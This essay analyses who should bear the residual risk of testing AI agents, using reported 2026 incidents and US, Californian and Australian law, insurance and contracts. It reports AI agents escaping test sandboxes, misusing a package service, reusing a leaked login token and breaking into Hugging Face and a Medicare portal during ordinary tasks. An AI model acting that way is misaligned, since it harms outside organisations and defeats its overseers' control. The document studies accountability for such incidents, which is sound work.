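Requiring someone to sign for the remaining risk establishes in advance who is responsible for refusing it. That would have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff let a run continue even though its agents were misusing the package service. In effect, the staff accepted a risk on behalf of every company those agents might reach. They probably didn't see it that way, and the decision shouldn't have been theirs.

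The framework suits a payroll system better than a research lab. Payroll software might change a few times a year, but a lab's training environments change constantly. An official who had to sign for each change would soon approve them as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands. It would be more practical for the official to authorise a type of run, with limits on the model, the tools and the network, and sign again only for runs outside those limits.

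Australia has applied a similar idea to AI. ASD wrote its November 2026 guidance on testing environments mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, who authorise tests of hacking ability. ASD wants organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access (threat modelling), plan for incidents, and use what they learn from failures in later tests.

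ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning would have given a leader good reason to refuse AISI's July set-up, in which only instructions kept agents from attacking people on the open internet. But the guidance doesn't cover agents already running in live systems, for which ASD has separate advice.

### Six candidates

Whoever accepts the remaining risk should understand the danger, have the power to reduce it, and be able to pay for any harm. What they gain also matters, because someone who profits from a risky run has a reason to approve it.

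| Candidate | What it knows | What it can change | What it gains | Whether it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | The most about the model and the task | The task, the instructions and often the sandbox | Results and recognition | No |
| Company leadership | Whatever staff report from every team | Everything, including whether the run happens | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Up to the company's assets and insurance |
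| Outside evaluator | The test environment, but less about the model | The test's network, monitoring and stop control | Fees or public knowledge | Little, if it's a small firm |
| Business customer | Its own data and systems | Which agents staff use and what they can reach | Cheaper or faster work | Often, for moderate losses |
| User | The task and the files involved | Folders, permissions and single approvals | Time | Rarely |
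| The state | Little, unless companies disclose it | The law, and its own tests | Tax revenue and better security | Yes, with taxpayers' money |

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For training and internal tests, that is usually the company's leadership, which has the most power to make changes and the most money. But leaders can lack the knowledge they need. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage, for example, didn't understand the significance of what an internal team had seen in May. Making leaders answer for the outcome would at least give them a reason to ask what their teams have seen.

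Researchers know more, but they are badly placed to accept the risk. A researcher who stops a run is certain to lose results, while the break-in this would prevent probably won't happen and would mostly hurt strangers. Researchers should be able to stop a run on their own authority, but someone else should decide whether a doubtful run continues.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when an outside evaluator is involved, because the evaluator and the developer share control. AISI chose the open connection and switched off the filters, while the developers had trained the models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public. If the reuse had harmed someone, the evaluator and both developers could each have blamed the other two.

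AISI told OpenAI about the activity on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs. OpenAI then said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, including who may ask for internet access, when a test must stop, and how quickly each side must report an incident. Agreeing on these points in advance would make it clearer who decides, but wouldn't by itself determine who pays for any harm.

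The state can always pay for the harm, but taxpayers had even less say in a risky run than the company's customers did. The state's main advantage is that it can change the rules for everyone. It can also take risks itself, as it did in AISI's tests, or be a victim, as Australia learned in September.

### When a product asks the user to decide

Once an agent is working for a customer, the customer has to make some of the decisions, because only they know which files matter or whether an email should go out. It's reasonable to leave a decision to someone who understands it and would bear most of the harm from a wrong answer.

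Letting users choose which folder to connect to Claude Cowork often passes that test. Someone who connects a folder of holiday photos knows roughly what they could lose. An accountant who connects a folder of clients' tax returns may understand the danger just as well, but the clients would suffer much of the harm and were never asked. The accountant's firm should set the limit there, because it has duties to those clients and probably has insurance.

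Anthropic makes a similar distinction based on expertise. It thinks administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary if the typical user couldn't judge an exception. But Cowork's users can also widen an agent's reach by adding connectors to outside services, and damage can then extend beyond the folder.

Clicking to approve a command is weak evidence that someone has accepted its risk. Many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, but a company could hardly argue that they had knowingly agreed to whatever it would have done. The employee whom Anthropic's researcher tricked in February had, in a sense, consented to a set-up task, but not to the theft of their credentials.

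Companies can also hand decisions to users just to have someone to blame. One sign of this is that the safe choice isn't practical. If an agent can't do its job until the user grants it access to the whole disk, the developer has in effect already made the decision.

### When a company bears only part of the loss

A company that cares only about its own money will add one term to the break-even rule:

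s × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here s is the share of the loss, L, that the company expects to bear. The company still pays the full cost of isolation, C, so any s below one makes isolation look less worthwhile than it is.

Suppose again that isolation costs $6 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 2%. If a break-in would cost $500 million in total, isolation prevents an expected $15 million in losses a year, well above its cost. Whether it saves the company money depends on how much of those losses the company would bear.

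| Share of the loss the company bears | Expected loss the company avoids | Company's result after the $6 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million worse off |
| 25% | $3.75 million | $2.25 million worse off |
| 40% | $6 million | Breaks even |
| 100% | $15 million | $9 million better off |

At 25%, the company saves $2.25 million a year by not isolating its agents, while outsiders' expected losses rise by $11.25 million. It would isolate them only if the total loss from a break-in exceeded $800 million, though society would benefit from isolation above $200 million.

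A company can also partially isolate its agents. Suppose each extra measure costs $3 million and halves the chance of a $500 million break-in, which starts at 8%. The first measure reduces the expected loss by $20 million, the second by $10 million, the third by $5 million and the fourth by $2.5 million. Society would want three measures, leaving a 1% chance. A company that bears a quarter of the loss would buy only the first, leaving a 4% chance. With measures like these, such a company leaves about four times as much risk as it should, however large the loss is.

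The share of the loss a company can expect to pay depends on how often someone traces a break-in to it. If it would pay half the loss from each traced break-in, and half were traced, its expected share would be 25%. Break-ins may well go unnoticed, since Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations after the Irregular tests and neither had noticed anything.

An incident can also cost the company responsible more than the damage it does to others. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for weeks after July and now faces several lawsuits. Together, these may well cost it more than the limited damage disclosed at Hugging Face. A widely publicized but mild incident can therefore make a company more careful than the damage alone would justify.

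A company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could cover at most 5%. The financial incentive to prevent harm is therefore weakest, relative to the damage, for the largest harms, though the company's leaders may care about more than its money.

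### Outsiders who never agreed

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its own role. Until Hugging Face learned the source, it couldn't ask the agents' owner what the agents had taken or whether they were still running. It had to treat the attack as hostile and pay its own staff to investigate.

Australia waited much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved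 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

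The delay left an Australian government server exposed to other attackers. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so it was apparently still open nearly three months after the agent used it. OpenAI didn't know what had happened for the first 54 days, which was a failure of monitoring. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the flaw while the server's owner didn't.

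OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said more cautiously that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He called the hack unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

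ASD's November guidance might not have prevented this, because the agent had an ordinary research task. To protect outsiders, a government would need rules for any agent with an outside connection, along with a deadline for telling the victim. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### California's suit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, and the best-known examples are physical, such as a polluted river.

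The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to provide details of those incidents.

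No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's own account supports some of them, confirming that staff saw some of the agents' activity in May and June, but it conflicts with others. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report says one of its own security tools alerted the company on 19 July.

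Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Other companies had similar incidents, but that wouldn't show that OpenAI had been careful enough.

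California Attorney General Bonta's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) bases the case on the principle that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That is an objection to a low s. But the remedies he seeks wouldn't do much for those already harmed. He wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, none of which would necessarily compensate Hugging Face for its staff's time.

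California's unfair competition law has long capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting each customer who saw a misleading statement could bring the total to billions of dollars. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either penalty.

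The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the agency had sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's unnamed source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). A demand for documents isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

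The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Its power over deception may explain its interest in marketing, since it can compare a company's promises with its conduct. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the harm is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. An outsider can't reasonably avoid someone else's agent, but the FTC might have to explain why a hacked company or a foreign government counts as a consumer. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also limited the agency's power to recover money, so the inquiry is more likely to change the companies' behaviour than to compensate anyone.

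### Hacking laws look for intent

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, the obvious charge would have been under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. This is the main federal hacking law, and it covers people who intentionally or knowingly get into a computer without authorisation. But no one at OpenAI is known to have told an agent to attack Hugging Face. As Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, and Congress may need to act.

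An agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or the company had the required intent. In August, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) interpreted a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California to mean that an agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. That makes sense when a user sends an agent to a site that has banned it. It's less clear how this applies when the agent chooses the target itself.

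A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI knew enough, since it kept running similar tests after its staff had seen agents get out. But knowing that an agent has escaped is different from knowing that it will attack Hugging Face. Continuing the tests might show recklessness, but even where the act punishes reckless damage, it generally requires that the access be intentional.

Victims can also sue under the act if they have lost at least $5,000. But Congress excluded claims over negligently designed software, and many of OpenAI's critics accuse it of something close to that. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found that some experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences, but that existing law offers no clear-cut answer.

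California offers plaintiffs a somewhat easier route. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, which also covers anyone who causes another's computer "to be accessed". LASST relies on a second law too, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

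The 2026 law removes one defense, but OpenAI can still dispute whether it could have foreseen the harm, and LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly. That is presumably why LASST also alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue, since the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST.

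### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so a victim doesn't need to prove intent to harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. This is essentially the break-even rule with losses to outsiders included. A company that skipped a worthwhile $6 million measure would then owe its victims the full loss, which pushes s back towards one.

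The plaintiff has to show what reasonable care would have been. That is difficult for the July incident, because AISI then considered open internet access normal for its hacking tests. It should be easier for later incidents, because ASD and others have published advice that a court can compare with what a company did. OpenAI's repairs after July are less useful to a plaintiff. American courts generally don't accept later fixes as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

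Victims may also go uncompensated because negligence law readily covers injuries and property damage, but often not purely financial losses. After a huge leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. A court might likewise deny compensation for staff time spent responding to a break-in, though a victim whose files an agent had destroyed would have a better argument.

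Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine because his contractors had failed to seal old shafts beneath it. The House of Lords decided in 1868 that he had to pay, even though he hadn't been careless himself, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. Anthropic's position after the Irregular tests was similar in some ways, although a court would have to decide whether the rule applies to software. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

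These rules differ most in who bears the residual risk. In the earlier example, a company that pays for isolation still has a 2% annual chance of causing a $500 million loss, or $10 million a year on average. If isolation counts as reasonable care, the victims bear that loss under negligence law. Under strict liability the company bears it, which gives the company a reason to consider running fewer dangerous tests. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the general point that liability rules affect how much of an activity people choose to do.

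But strict liability could discourage useful tests, since an accident could bankrupt the evaluator, while everyone benefits if it discovers a dangerous ability. Strict liability might also give outsiders less reason to protect themselves, unless courts reduced payments to careless victims. Some of the credentials OpenAI's agents used were in a public dataset, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws. Neither fact excuses the attack, but someone needs a reason to fix such weaknesses.

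Legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would award extra damages when a smaller incident reveals a practice that could have led to an uninsurable disaster, so the company would pay for some of the larger risk while it still has money. The Hugging Face attack could be such a case, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened, and nobody has a good way to do that.

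### Contracts and insurance

Companies can divide losses between themselves by contract. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could agree that whoever controls the network pays if it's left open by mistake, or that the developer pays for anything its model does with the filters off. Either agreement would be better than arguing afterwards about who pays. A contract can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, and it won't help them if the company that agreed to pay has no money.

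Hugging Face may have had an advantage over most outsiders because OpenAI was its customer. If its terms with OpenAI forbade break-ins, Hugging Face might be able to claim for breach of contract without proving intent or carelessness. As far as the published documents show, Services Australia had no such relationship with OpenAI to support a claim over its Medicare portal.

Insurance lets a company swap an uncertain loss for a regular premium, and it makes victims more likely to be paid. An insurer can charge less to a company that isolates its agents properly, so the insurer has a financial reason to inspect the company's sandboxes. But if the insurer can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one, careful companies pay the same premium as careless ones.

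The largest risks may be uninsurable. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Even in an ordinary legal dispute over copyright, Anthropic's insurance hadn't fully covered the $1.5 billion settlement.

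Accounts of the warning differ on how much insurance capacity the harm could exceed. The headline of *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) refers to the capacity of any single insurer. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), part of a suit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, says the amended filing described a harm that might be too large for the whole insurance industry combined. The difference matters because several insurers can share a risk that is too large for one, but victims or the state bear any loss beyond what the whole industry can cover.

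The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each operator has to buy insurance, and all operators contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The law caps the industry's total liability, and Congress has to decide what to do about damage above the cap. Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause.

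A similar scheme for AI developers would give victims a larger fund to claim from and make each company partly responsible for its competitors' mistakes. This would give companies a reason to examine one another's sandboxes closely, though it sounds unfair to the careful ones. Since 1979, nuclear operators have had an institute for inspecting one another's plants, which they set up in response to the Three Mile Island accident.
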